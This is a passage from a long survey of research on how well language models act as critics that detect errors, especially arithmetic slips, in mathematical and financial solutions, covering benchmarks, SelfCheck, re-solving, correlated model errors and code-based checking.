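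Ai and colleagues also trained three smaller models on 173,000 solutions with labelled steps. The smallest InternVL model improved from 8% to 54% on reasoning errors, but only from 8% to 22% on numerical errors and from 2% to 8% on symbolic ones. GPT-4o supplied many of the training labels, so its weakness on calculation errors may have limited what the smaller models could learn.

### Calculation errors in long reasoning

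The clearest reversal comes from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its test set, DeltaBench, has 1,236 pieces of reasoning, averaging about 4,400 tokens, by the reasoning models QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The problems cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning.

Because such reasoning has too many steps to label one by one, He and colleagues divided it into sections that each deal with one sub-task. Human annotators marked the sections that contained errors, and the critics had to list all of those sections.

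Among the five most common types of error, most critics did best on calculation errors and worst on strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had an F1 score of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. F1 here combines the detection rate with *precision*, the share of flagged sections that are wrong. The F1 score in ProcessBench instead combines accuracy on wrong solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

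The results of EIC-Math and DeltaBench may be compatible, because they compare calculation errors with different kinds of error. Calculation errors could be harder to catch than the other errors in EIC-Math, which often contradict the problem, as a misread number does, or common knowledge, as an hour of 50 minutes does. A strategy error in a long piece of reasoning can be much harder to catch than a calculation error, because the approach may look sensible until a critic has followed it for several pages. The critic can check a calculation without judging the whole approach, because a calculation has a definite answer.

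Even on calculation errors, the easiest type, DeepSeek-V3 scored only 36%. The best critic overall, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8%. It caught 57% of the wrong sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 27.0%, so being able to reason at length did not automatically make a model a good critic.

In DeltaBench, the critics' scores fell markedly as the reasoning grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. Length was not a problem in EIC-Math, where the solutions were short. Calculation errors made up 17.9% of the errors in DeltaBench reasoning written by QwQ but only 3.1% of those in reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so a critic that was poor at arithmetic would miss a larger share of QwQ's errors.

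### How false alarms add up

False alarms do more harm as solutions get longer. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and a critic flags 90% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones.

If false alarms are independent across steps, the chance that the critic passes all 20 steps of a fully correct solution is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it flags about 64% of such solutions.

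In 1,000 of these solutions, about 200 of the 20,000 steps are wrong. The critic flags 180 of the wrong steps and 990 of the 19,800 correct ones, so only about 15% of its 1,170 flags point to a real error.

Filtering solutions with the same critic raises the share that are fully correct from about 82% to about 98%, but only 30% of the solutions pass. That may be acceptable if another solution is very easy to generate, but a person who had to read every objection would soon stop trusting the critic.

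Catching more errors would hardly help. Even if the critic caught every error, only 17% of its flags would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of correct flags to about 65%, and the critic would flag fewer than 10% of the fully correct solutions.

### False alarms in financial statements

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) found an extreme case of this problem in recent models. The test uses the published accounts of 43 large American companies. Panda created each error by changing one number in a company's accounts, usually by 0.5% to 20%. The models had to decide whether each set of accounts was consistent. The sample had 43 sets without errors and 62 with one.

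Seven of the fourteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 62 sets with errors, a detection rate of 100%. They also flagged all 43 clean sets, so their verdicts did not distinguish sets with errors from clean ones.

GPT-4.1 raised false alarms on 41 of the clean sets. Panda read its explanations and found that in 39 cases it had correctly calculated a real discrepancy but misidentified the cause. For Cisco, the model added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and flagged the accounts because they gave current assets as $35.0 billion. The total also included assets that the simplified accounts did not list, such as prepaid expenses, so recomputing it from the listed items could not show whether it was wrong.

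The prompt probably made this worse, because its checklist of simplified relationships could lead the models to treat any missing item as an error. The seven models might do much better with different instructions, so the result shows a risk of using them this way but is not a fair estimate of how well they can check accounts.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, initially caught every error without false alarms using the same checklist. But many of the altered numbers had decimals, such as $534.66 million, in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered numbers, the model's detection rate fell to 79%, still without false alarms. Some of its earlier success had come from noticing odd-looking numbers rather than checking sums.

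Four other models flagged some clean sets and passed others, so their results by type are more informative. Panda's arithmetic errors are totals that don't match their parts. In most of the cross-statement errors, a quantity such as net income differs between two statements, so a critic can often find the error by comparing two written numbers. The table gives the percentage of each group that the models flagged.

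| Model | Clean accounts | Arithmetic errors | Cross-statement errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.9 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.2 | 43.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 74.4 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7 | 87.5 | 83.3 |

All four models flagged accounts with an arithmetic error about as often as error-free ones. Three of them were much more likely to flag accounts with cross-statement errors. The small models in the Validation Gap experiments showed a similar pattern.

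The evidence is limited because there were only 16 arithmetic errors. Because some items are missing from the page, many totals in the clean accounts don't match the parts shown, so even a critic that adds correctly can't easily tell which totals are wrong. A conventional program that checked only relationships certain to hold caught two of the 16 errors.

### Overall performance on natural errors

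Two of the main tests of critics use mathematical solutions with natural errors, but they give little information about calculation errors in particular. One is ProcessBench, which tests whether critics can find the first wrong step. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the tests that don't measure detection by type of error.

GPT-4o's overall scores on ProcessBench fall as the problems get harder. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), which collects published results, lists its F1 scores as 79.2 on GSM8K, 63.6 on the harder MATH collection, and 51.4 and 53.5 on two sets of olympiad-level problems. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced ProcessBench, found that the reasoning model o1-mini did better than GPT-4o. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* gives no ProcessBench scores for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, although it lists their results on a newer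 and harder test.

That test comes from Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*. They gave 80 recent competition problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions. Most of the problems are open-ended and many require a proof, so a critic can't simply check the final answer. Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong.

Scores on the older test, ProcessBench, were a poor guide to scores on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

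Pandit and colleagues summarize each critic's performance on individual steps with two averages of the same two rates, the share of correct steps it accepts and the share of wrong steps it flags. If *m* is the ordinary average and *h* is the harmonic mean (the same formula as the ProcessBench F1 score), then the two rates are

m ± √(m² − mh).

GPT-5 has *m* = 86.5% and *h* = 85.8%, which gives rates of about 94% and 79%. The formula doesn't show which rate is which, but Pandit and colleagues found that critics generally erred towards approval, so the lower rate is probably the detection rate. The table shows the results of the same calculation for five critics, under the same assumption.

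| Critic | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |

The weaker critics have few false alarms because they accept almost everything. But on the financial statements, GPT-4.1 flagged nearly every clean set. A critic's readiness to object can therefore change with the task, and a rate from one task may not predict the rate on another well.

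Even GPT-5's false alarm rate of 6% per step would lead it to object to about 71% of fully correct 20-step solutions if false alarms were independent. They probably cluster in difficult solutions, which would make the figure lower. When Pandit and colleagues counted a solution as wrong if it had any wrong step, the average of GPT-5's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones was 89.7%, so its false alarm rate for whole solutions must have been well below 71%.

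These detection rates cover more than calculation slips, because the experts also marked a step wrong if it lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier error. In the two misses that Pandit and colleagues describe in detail, the critic accepted a general claim that the solution had proved at only one point, and a proof that left out a possible case. Their main results compare tasks, critics and the models that wrote the solutions, but not types of error.

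More reasoning before the verdict raised gpt-oss-120B's step-level F1 score from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among several quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic benefits more from examining each step at length than from making several quick judgments.

A critic's written comments may not show whether it recomputed anything. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reproduces the Hard2Verify prompt, which instructs the critic to write one or two sentences about each step and not to reveal its scratch work.

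### Frontier models in 2026

Recent studies of proof checking suggest that the main weakness of smaller critics is still that they miss errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed errors 13.3 percentage points more often than frontier models, while the two groups' false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points on average.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. In a set of 140 wrong proofs and 60 correct ones, the strictest of twelve prompts, "Extreme Skeptic", caught 108 of the wrong proofs, or 77%. Small models became more reliable when given a set of prompts that made them look for errors in different ways.

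*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) takes a similar approach to difficult proofs, where a single check may miss an intricate error. Its critic, a specially trained model with 35 billion parameters, checks each proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if it passes every check. The system scored 82.1 on a version of F1, substantially higher than GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

Under this rule, a single objection is enough to reject a proof, whereas Hard2Verify uses a majority vote. The rule should catch more errors, but it also rejects more correct proofs. If each check had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, eight checks would reject 34% of correct proofs. Repeated checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the real share could be much smaller.

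Outside mathematics, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on research manuscripts with 145 known errors. Mistakes in statistical claims and p-values were the easiest to catch. Pixtral-Large found about 70% of them, but Qwen2.5-VL found less than 30%. Neither model found any errors that reversed a trend, such as an increase that should have been a decrease.

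The models missed most of the errors. A prompt telling them to verify the manuscript raised their combined detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. The high detection rate for statistical errors is another case in which numerical mistakes were easier to catch than other kinds, although a wrong p-value can also reflect a mistake of interpretation rather than calculation.

No published test of the strongest models of late 2026 appears to report detection and false alarm rates for calculation slips in natural solutions separately from other errors. GPT-4 missed a third of slips in school problems in EIC-Math, but that result is a poor guide to these newer models, which are far better at mathematics and can write out a calculation before giving a verdict. Their high scores on proofs don't establish how often they catch an arithmetic slip in a long solution, because those scores combine many kinds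 of error.

A useful test would mix calculation errors that models make naturally with correct steps of similar difficulty. It would report results for arithmetic and algebra separately and record whether the critic could run code, which can change the results considerably.

### How well people do

Most of these tests use human labels as the correct answers, so they can't measure how often people miss calculation errors. But Song and colleagues measured human performance on PRMBench. People scored 83.8 on a combined measure of how well they judged correct and wrong steps. The best of 25 models, a version of Gemini 2.0 that reasons before answering, scored 68.8.

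These scores show that people also made mistakes on this kind of task, but not how many calculation errors they would catch, because PRMBench has no category for such errors.

Careful human checking also takes a lot of time. Labeling Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of work, or at least 16 minutes per step, including several rounds of review. The experts had official solutions to consult, which someone checking a new result would not have.

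## Working the step or the problem again without tools

A critic can recompute a step without a calculator by writing the calculation out again. But it has usually just read the solution's result and may copy it, as the Qwen3-8B critic did with x + 44. Methods for recomputing in text therefore differ mainly in how much of the solution they hide from the model that does the calculation.

### SelfCheck

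In *SelfCheck*, Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) designed an early method that hides the result of the step. They were responding to a finding by Ling and colleagues (2023) that a model asked directly to check an answer approved it more than 90% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. On the GSM8K school problems, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones. On the harder MATH collection, it accepted every solution.

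Miao and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. A checker has to understand the step, find the information it depends on and judge it, all at once. Checking is also rarer than solving in the text that models learn from, and a checker is likely to make the same mistakes as the solver. SelfCheck splits the job into four stages and makes a separate request to the model for each, containing only what that stage needs.

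Their example is a problem about the complex numbers z for which the real part of 1/z is 1/6. Writing z as x + yi, the solution correctly reaches 6x = x² + y² in step 4, which is the equation of a circle. Step 5 completes the square and gets (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4 instead of (x − 3)² + y² = 9. The line looks sound because 9/4 is the square of 3/2. The later steps use the same wrong radius and give the area as 9π/4 instead of 9π.

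SelfCheck handles step 5 as follows:

1. **Target extraction.** The model reads the problem and the solution up to step 5, and describes in one sentence what the step does. It answers that the step completes the square to put the equation into the standard form of a circle. The prompt asks for a brief answer that doesn't copy the steps, which helps to keep the wrong result out of the description.
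2. **Information collection.** The model picks out the sentences of the problem and the earlier steps that step 5 directly follows from. Here it needs only step 4.
3. **Step regeneration.** The model receives the aim and the equation from step 4, but not step 5 itself. It completes the square and gets (x − 3)² + y² = 9.
4. **Result comparison.** The model compares the two versions and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it. The two circles have different centres and radii, so it reports a contradiction.

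The "not directly related" verdict is for steps with more than one valid result, such as an equation that can be simplified in different ways.

SelfCheck then turns the verdicts on all the steps into a score for the whole solution. If *c* is the number of contradicted steps and *u* the number of steps with an unrelated result, the score is

w = 2 / (1 + e^(c + 0.3u)).

A solution with no failed checks scores 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54 and two lower it to 0.24. One unrelated result lowers it only to 0.85. A single contradiction doesn't rule out a solution, because the checks are sometimes wrong. Supported steps add nothing to the score, so length alone can't raise it.

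Miao and colleagues used the scores to weight votes between several solutions to the same problem. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote two solutions to each problem. When the two answers differ, an unweighted vote picks one at random, so the scores can help only when exactly one solution is right. The published accuracies show in what share of these cases SelfCheck gave the correct solution the higher score. The table gives the accuracy of the unweighted and weighted votes in percent, with that share in brackets. Choosing at random would give a share of 50%.

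| Solver and checker | GSM8K | MathQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, checked by GPT-3.5 | 71.7 → 74.3 (61%) | 59.2 → 64.6 (70%) | 35.8 → 38.0 (59%) |
| GPT-4, checked by GPT-4 | 87.1 → 86.9 (48%) | 78.3 → 80.9 (74%) | 47.9 → 51.3 (67%) |
| GPT-4, checked by GPT-3.5 | 87.1 → 88.1 (62%) | 78.3 → 81.2 (76%) | 47.9 → 48.9 (55%) |

SelfCheck was usually better than chance but far from reliable. On the two easier collections, the weaker GPT-3.5 checked GPT-4's solutions slightly better than GPT-4 did. Miao and colleagues think this is because two different models are less likely to make the same mistake. They may be right, but the difference on GSM8K is only about six problems out of 500.

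SelfCheck can also filter solutions. As Miao and colleagues raised the score that a GPT-3.5 solution needed to pass, the share of passing solutions that were correct rose from 67.5% to 76.5% on GSM8K, from 59.4% to 82.2% on MathQA and from 34.6% to 50.8% on MATH. The stricter filter also rejected more of the correct solutions.

### What hiding the result adds

Miao and colleagues compared SelfCheck with simpler prompts on 100 MathQA problems, using GPT-3.5, to find out which parts of its design matter. The accuracy in the table is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

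| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Check the whole solution at once | 55.0% |
| Check each step in a single prompt | 57.2% |
| Check each step, given only the relevant information | 63.1% |
| The same, with a worked example of a check | 64.2% |
| SelfCheck | 66.7% |

Simply asking whether a step is correct was barely better than guessing. Narrowing down the information raised accuracy by 5.9 points, which was most of the improvement over that prompt. Redoing the step without seeing the original added another 3.6 points, or 2.5 compared with the version that had a worked example. With only 100 problems, differences that small could be partly due to chance.

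The direct checks also involved more than re-reading. Their prompt included calculation errors among the things to look for, and the worked example showed a checker recalculating each equation. The last two rows are therefore closer to a comparison between recomputing with the original result in view and recomputing without it. The evidence modestly favours hiding the result, but it doesn't separate calculation slips from other errors.

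SelfCheck is better suited to catching slips than setup errors because it takes the aim of a step from the step itself. Suppose a solution to the pens problem adds 37 and 48. If SelfCheck extracts the aim "add the number of boxes to the number of pens per box", the model will also get 85 and support the step. If the aim is "find the total number of pens", the model will probably multiply and expose the error. If the solution instead contains the slip 37 × 48 = 1,766, the model will redo the multiplication with either kind of aim.

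The method is also expensive. At four requests per step, a 20-step solution needs 80.

### Solving the whole problem again

A critic that re-solves the problem sees none of the solution, including its choice of method, so it can expose a setup error as easily as a calculation slip. But it has to be able to solve the problem, and it will object to a correct solution whenever its own answer is wrong.

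The easiest way to check an answer without tools is to run the same model several times and see whether the answers agree. This helps only if the model's wrong answers vary between attempts. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) measured how much they vary, using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and 100 MATH problems. When the model completed its reasoning eight times from the same first 10%, pairs of answers agreed 98.8% of the time on the 83 problems it could solve and 67.1% of the time on the 17 it got wrong.

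Disagreement was therefore a good warning sign, but the wrong answers were far from random. When the attempts shared the first half of the reasoning, agreement on the wrong problems rose to 86.9%, probably because that half often contained the mistake or was leading to it. This is a reason to hide the working as well as the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, agreement was a much weaker signal. A smaller model's answers agreed 60.5% of the time on problems it could solve and 44.8% on the others.

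*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared a model with and without reasoning on 500 MATH problems. With reasoning, its repeated attempts produced 339 different answers instead of 522, so when it was wrong, it was more likely to repeat the same error. But it was also wrong less often, which cut the number of problems exposed to this risk by a factor of 2.7. When a critic re-solves problems with the same model, longer reasoning therefore leaves fewer errors, but they are harder to notice.

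### Working backwards from the answer

A critic can also put the claimed answer into the problem and see whether it fits. For an equation, this means substituting the answer for x. In x² − 6x + 5 = 0, x = 4 gives 16 − 24 + 5 = −3, so it is wrong. Substituting x = 5 gives 0, so it passes. The check can't show that a solution that gives only x = 5 has missed the other answer, x = 1.

Weng and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to word problems in a method called Self-Verification. As Miao and colleagues describe it, the model hides one fact in the problem, treats the claimed answer as true and tries to recover the hidden fact. For the pens, this amounts to the earlier check of dividing 1,766 by 48, which doesn't give 37.

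This can expose setup errors too. In the earlier problem about Maila's 120-page book, the solution forgot the 12 pages she had read the day before and concluded that she should read 48 pages tomorrow. If 48 pages are half of what is left, then 96 pages are left. Adding the 12 pages from yesterday and the 24 from today makes a 132-page book, which contradicts the problem. The critic has to check the answer against the facts in the problem, because putting 48 back into the solution's equation, which leaves out the 12 pages, would show no error.

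Miao and colleagues object that the method assumes a correct answer is enough to recover every fact in the question, which is often untrue. If a shop has 1,800 pens and the question is how many boxes of 48 it can fill, the answer is 37. But any number of pens from 1,776 to 1,823 gives the same answer, so a critic working backwards from 37 can't recover the 1,800. They therefore consider the method suitable only for simpler collections such as GSM8K.

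### Finding the error with the right solution in hand

Re-solving a problem can show that the final answer is wrong, but the critic still has to find the mistake. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested how well models find it when given a correct solution, which is in effect the best possible result of re-solving.

They used 1,002 wrong solutions to school problems from GSM8K and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder problems from MATH, all of which they call student solutions. The critic had to name the first wrong step. It saw the student's solution either alone, with a correct reference solution, or with a *corrected student solution*. The same model wrote the corrected solution with the help of the reference, keeping the student's approach and changing only what was wrong. The table shows how often each model correctly named the first wrong step, in percent.

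| Model | School: student only | With reference | With corrected version | Harder: student only | With reference | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
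| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Guessing would score 18.3% on the school problems and 9.5% on the harder ones. The reference solution helped most models, but the best of them still named the wrong step in more than a third of the school problems and about half of the harder ones. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so stronger models would probably score higher.

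Srivatsa and colleagues attribute the difficulty to poor alignment between the student's solution and the reference solution. In one of their examples, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference takes three steps without it. The two solutions share no intermediate result until the student's fourth step.

The pens example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a student calculates 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 286, then adds them to get 1,766. A reference solution might calculate 37 × 50 = 1,850 and subtract 37 × 2 = 74 to get the correct answer, 1,776. None of its intermediate numbers match the student's, so it doesn't show where the mistake is. A corrected version of the student's solution has 1,480, 296 and 1,776. The first number that differs from the student's is 296, so the mistake is in 37 × 8.

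To test the explanation, they trained a statistical model to predict when a critic would find the error. The best predictor, with 17.9% of the total importance, was how closely the reference or corrected solution matched the student's work up to the mistake. Whether the critic could solve the problem itself accounted for only 1.1%. These figures show association, not cause, but they fit the results in the table.

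Corrected solutions can be wrong even when the model is very good at solving such problems. Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse when it had to correct the student's work first. It often left the student's mistake in place and then made further false deductions to reach the reference answer, in one case even though it could solve the step correctly on its own. When Srivatsa and colleagues checked 90 of the corrected solutions by hand, more than 93% were correct for most models but only 69.6% for this one. Knowing the right answer gave the model a target to work towards, much like the hints that led Claude to invent supporting steps.

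SelfCheck avoids the alignment problem by redoing one step at a time, starting from the solution's own earlier steps, so any error it finds is already tied to a specific step. A critic could combine the two methods by re-solving the whole problem first and redoing individual steps only if the answers differ.

### Rechecks inside a model's own reasoning

Reasoning models also recheck their own work before they answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models, including Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, on competition problems and the MATH collection. GPT-5 labeled the steps in which a model comments on its own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these steps were *rechecks*, meaning attempts to verify an earlier result, and most of the others reconsidered the approach.

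About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written. A human annotator labelled 1,000 such steps from the study and found a similar pattern, with 428 rechecks that confirmed the model's work and 54 that corrected an error.

The figure doesn't show that rechecks miss most errors, because the share of rechecks that confirm the earlier result also depends on how many results were wrong. Suppose a model rechecks 1,000 results. If 100 are wrong and it catches all of them, 90% of its rechecks confirm the earlier result. If 200 are wrong and it catches only half of them, the share is still 90%.

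The labels don't distinguish a recheck that confirms a correct result from one that misses a real error, because the instructions to GPT-5 put both in the same category. Measuring the detection rate would require finding out which of the original results were wrong and counting how many of those the model corrected.

Another experiment shows that the rechecks do some good. Whenever a model began a recheck, Long and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. This shortened the reasoning by 11% to 13% on average but lowered the three tested models' average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. When they then suppressed only the rechecks that resembled earlier unnecessary ones, average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original.

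These rechecks are also a weaker test than SelfCheck, because the model redoes the work with its earlier result still in context, such as the 1,766 it wrote for the multiplication.

### What agreement is worth

Recomputing can expose an error only if the second calculation is correct or goes wrong in a different way from the first. The benefit is easy to calculate for two solvers.

Suppose the first solver is right 90% of the time, and the second is right on 90% of the problems that the first gets right. They then agree on the correct answer in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Let *s* be the chance that, when the first solver is wrong, the second gives the same wrong answer. They agree on a wrong answer in 0.1 × *s* of cases, so the share of agreed answers that are wrong is

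0.1*s* / (0.81 + 0.1*s*).

If *s* is 2%, this is 0.002 / 0.812, or about 0.25%. If *s* is 50%, it is 0.05 / 0.86, or about 5.8%. The first solver's error rate was 10% before any check, so agreement cuts it by a factor of about 40 when errors are nearly independent, but by less than half when they are strongly shared.

(If the second solver is also right exactly 90% of the time overall, the second figure falls slightly, to between 5.3% and 5.6%.)

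A critic that re-solves the problem misses an error only when it makes the same error, so its detection rate is 1 − *s*, or 98% in the first case and 50% in the second. Its false alarm rate is 10% in both cases, because it fails on 10% of the problems that the first solver got right. A more accurate critic raises fewer false alarms, but it won't necessarily detect more errors if its remaining errors are the same as the solver's.

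### Independently written programs

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a vote among the programs decides each output. The method is very reliable if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption. 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to qualify, and then ran on a million random inputs.

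Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

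About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and some looked right on the page. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but the computer's limited precision led to wrong results in borderline cases. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0° and forgot that the angle can also be 180°.

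Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. Working at different universities had not prevented this, since all the shared faults they had analysed so far involved programs from both universities. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce such faults.

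Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write programs. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was one geometrical mistake that several models made in all three languages.

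Voting was still worthwhile. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three programs failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting could remove the errors of one very poor program, but not errors that two of the three programs shared.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so we might expect them to share mistakes. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, where most questions had ten options, the figures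 were 42% and 13%.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, less than the effect of a moderate difference in accuracy. A second strong model from another company may therefore be a less independent checker than it seems.

Kim and colleagues also tested re-solving, in which one model judges others by comparing their answers with its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

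The 60% applies only when both models are wrong, while *s* in the calculation above also depends on how often the second model fails on questions the first got wrong. If the second model failed on half of those questions and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those failures, *s* would be 30%, and about 3.6% of agreed answers would be wrong.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right option.

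Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often models make the same error in calculations. They offer only a few wrong answers, often including one designed to be tempting, while a wrong product can be almost any number. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared the answers of four models from different families. All four gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 GPQA science questions, but on none of 530 mathematics problems. In the science cases, the models shared an assumption or a convention, such as which unit to use for a result.

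Even with no cases in 530 problems, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Four models are also less likely than two to make the same mistake, so a single critic that re-solves a problem would do worse than this panel. Some unanimous answers marked wrong may in fact be right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models in a small GPQA sample, but lists flawed questions as one possible explanation.

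*LLMs as a Jury* assumes that arithmetic slips scatter, so that two models rarely make the same one. This is plausible, and it would put *s* for slips near the low end of the calculation. But there is evidence that when models add, carry errors are most common in particular sums, and a wrong answer often differs from the right one in a single digit. Two models with similar methods could therefore both slip on 37 × 48 and write 1,766. There appears to be no published measurement of how often this happens.

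Choosing a checker that differs from the solver should reduce the risk that it repeats the solver's error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten tests, including GSM8K and the AIME mathematics competition. The study estimated how differently two models organize their text by measuring how well a compression program could use one model's answers to shorten the other's. Its index of shared wrong answers, on which 0 means no more than chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, and the study did not test whether choosing models this way makes a better panel.

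A critic that resembles the solver may also grade too generously. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured similarity by how much models' mistakes overlap, and found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

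## Critics that write and run code

A computer that multiplies 37 by 48 always gets 1,776. A critic can write a small program for the calculation, usually in Python, and so avoid the slips it might make or copy when it calculates in text. But it still has to write the program correctly, and which errors the program can reveal depends on what the critic bases it on.

### Three programs for the pens

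The narrowest program evaluates one equation from the solution. For the line 37 × 48 = 1,766, the critic can run `print(37 * 48 == 1766)`, which prints "False". This shows which line is wrong, and the critic can write it without understanding the problem. But because the program tests only the arithmetic, it would pass 37 + 48 = 85, even though counting the pens requires multiplication.

A longer program translates the whole solution. It keeps the solution's method but lets the computer supply every result:

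```
boxes = 37
pens_per_box = 48
total = boxes * pens_per_box
print(total)
```

The program prints 1776, and the critic compares this with the solution's answer. This also catches mistakes made between equations. If a solution correctly calculates 37 × 48 = 1,776 but concludes that there are 1,766 pens, its only equation is true, but its answer differs from the program's output. The critic misses setup errors, because a program that faithfully translates 37 + 48 = 85 also adds the numbers instead of multiplying them. It can also miss a calculation error if it types 1766 into the program instead of making the computer multiply.

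The critic can also ignore the solution and write a program from the problem alone. In this example, the program would look the same as the one above, but the critic would have chosen the multiplication itself, so the output contradicts both 1,766 and 85. This method is re-solving with a computer doing the arithmetic, and it has the same weaknesses as re-solving in text.

| Program written from | Slip (37 × 48 = 1,766) | Right product, wrong number in the conclusion | Setup error (37 + 48 = 85) |
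|---|---|---|---|
| One equation | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The whole solution | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| The problem | Caught | Caught | Caught |

In practice, most critics receive both the problem and the solution, and their programs often mix these approaches.

In 2023, a method called code-based self-verification had GPT-4 write code to check its own answers, then revise any that failed. CRITIC (2024) had models criticize and correct their answers using external tools. Themis (2024) built tools such as a calculator and a calendar into a reward model, a model trained to score answers.

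### A code filter for small models

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) investigated whether very small models can check solutions reliably. They began with bare equations that add and subtract three to ten three-digit numbers. For each length, they generated 500 correct equations and 500 with results off by up to 5%, so the wrong results looked plausible.

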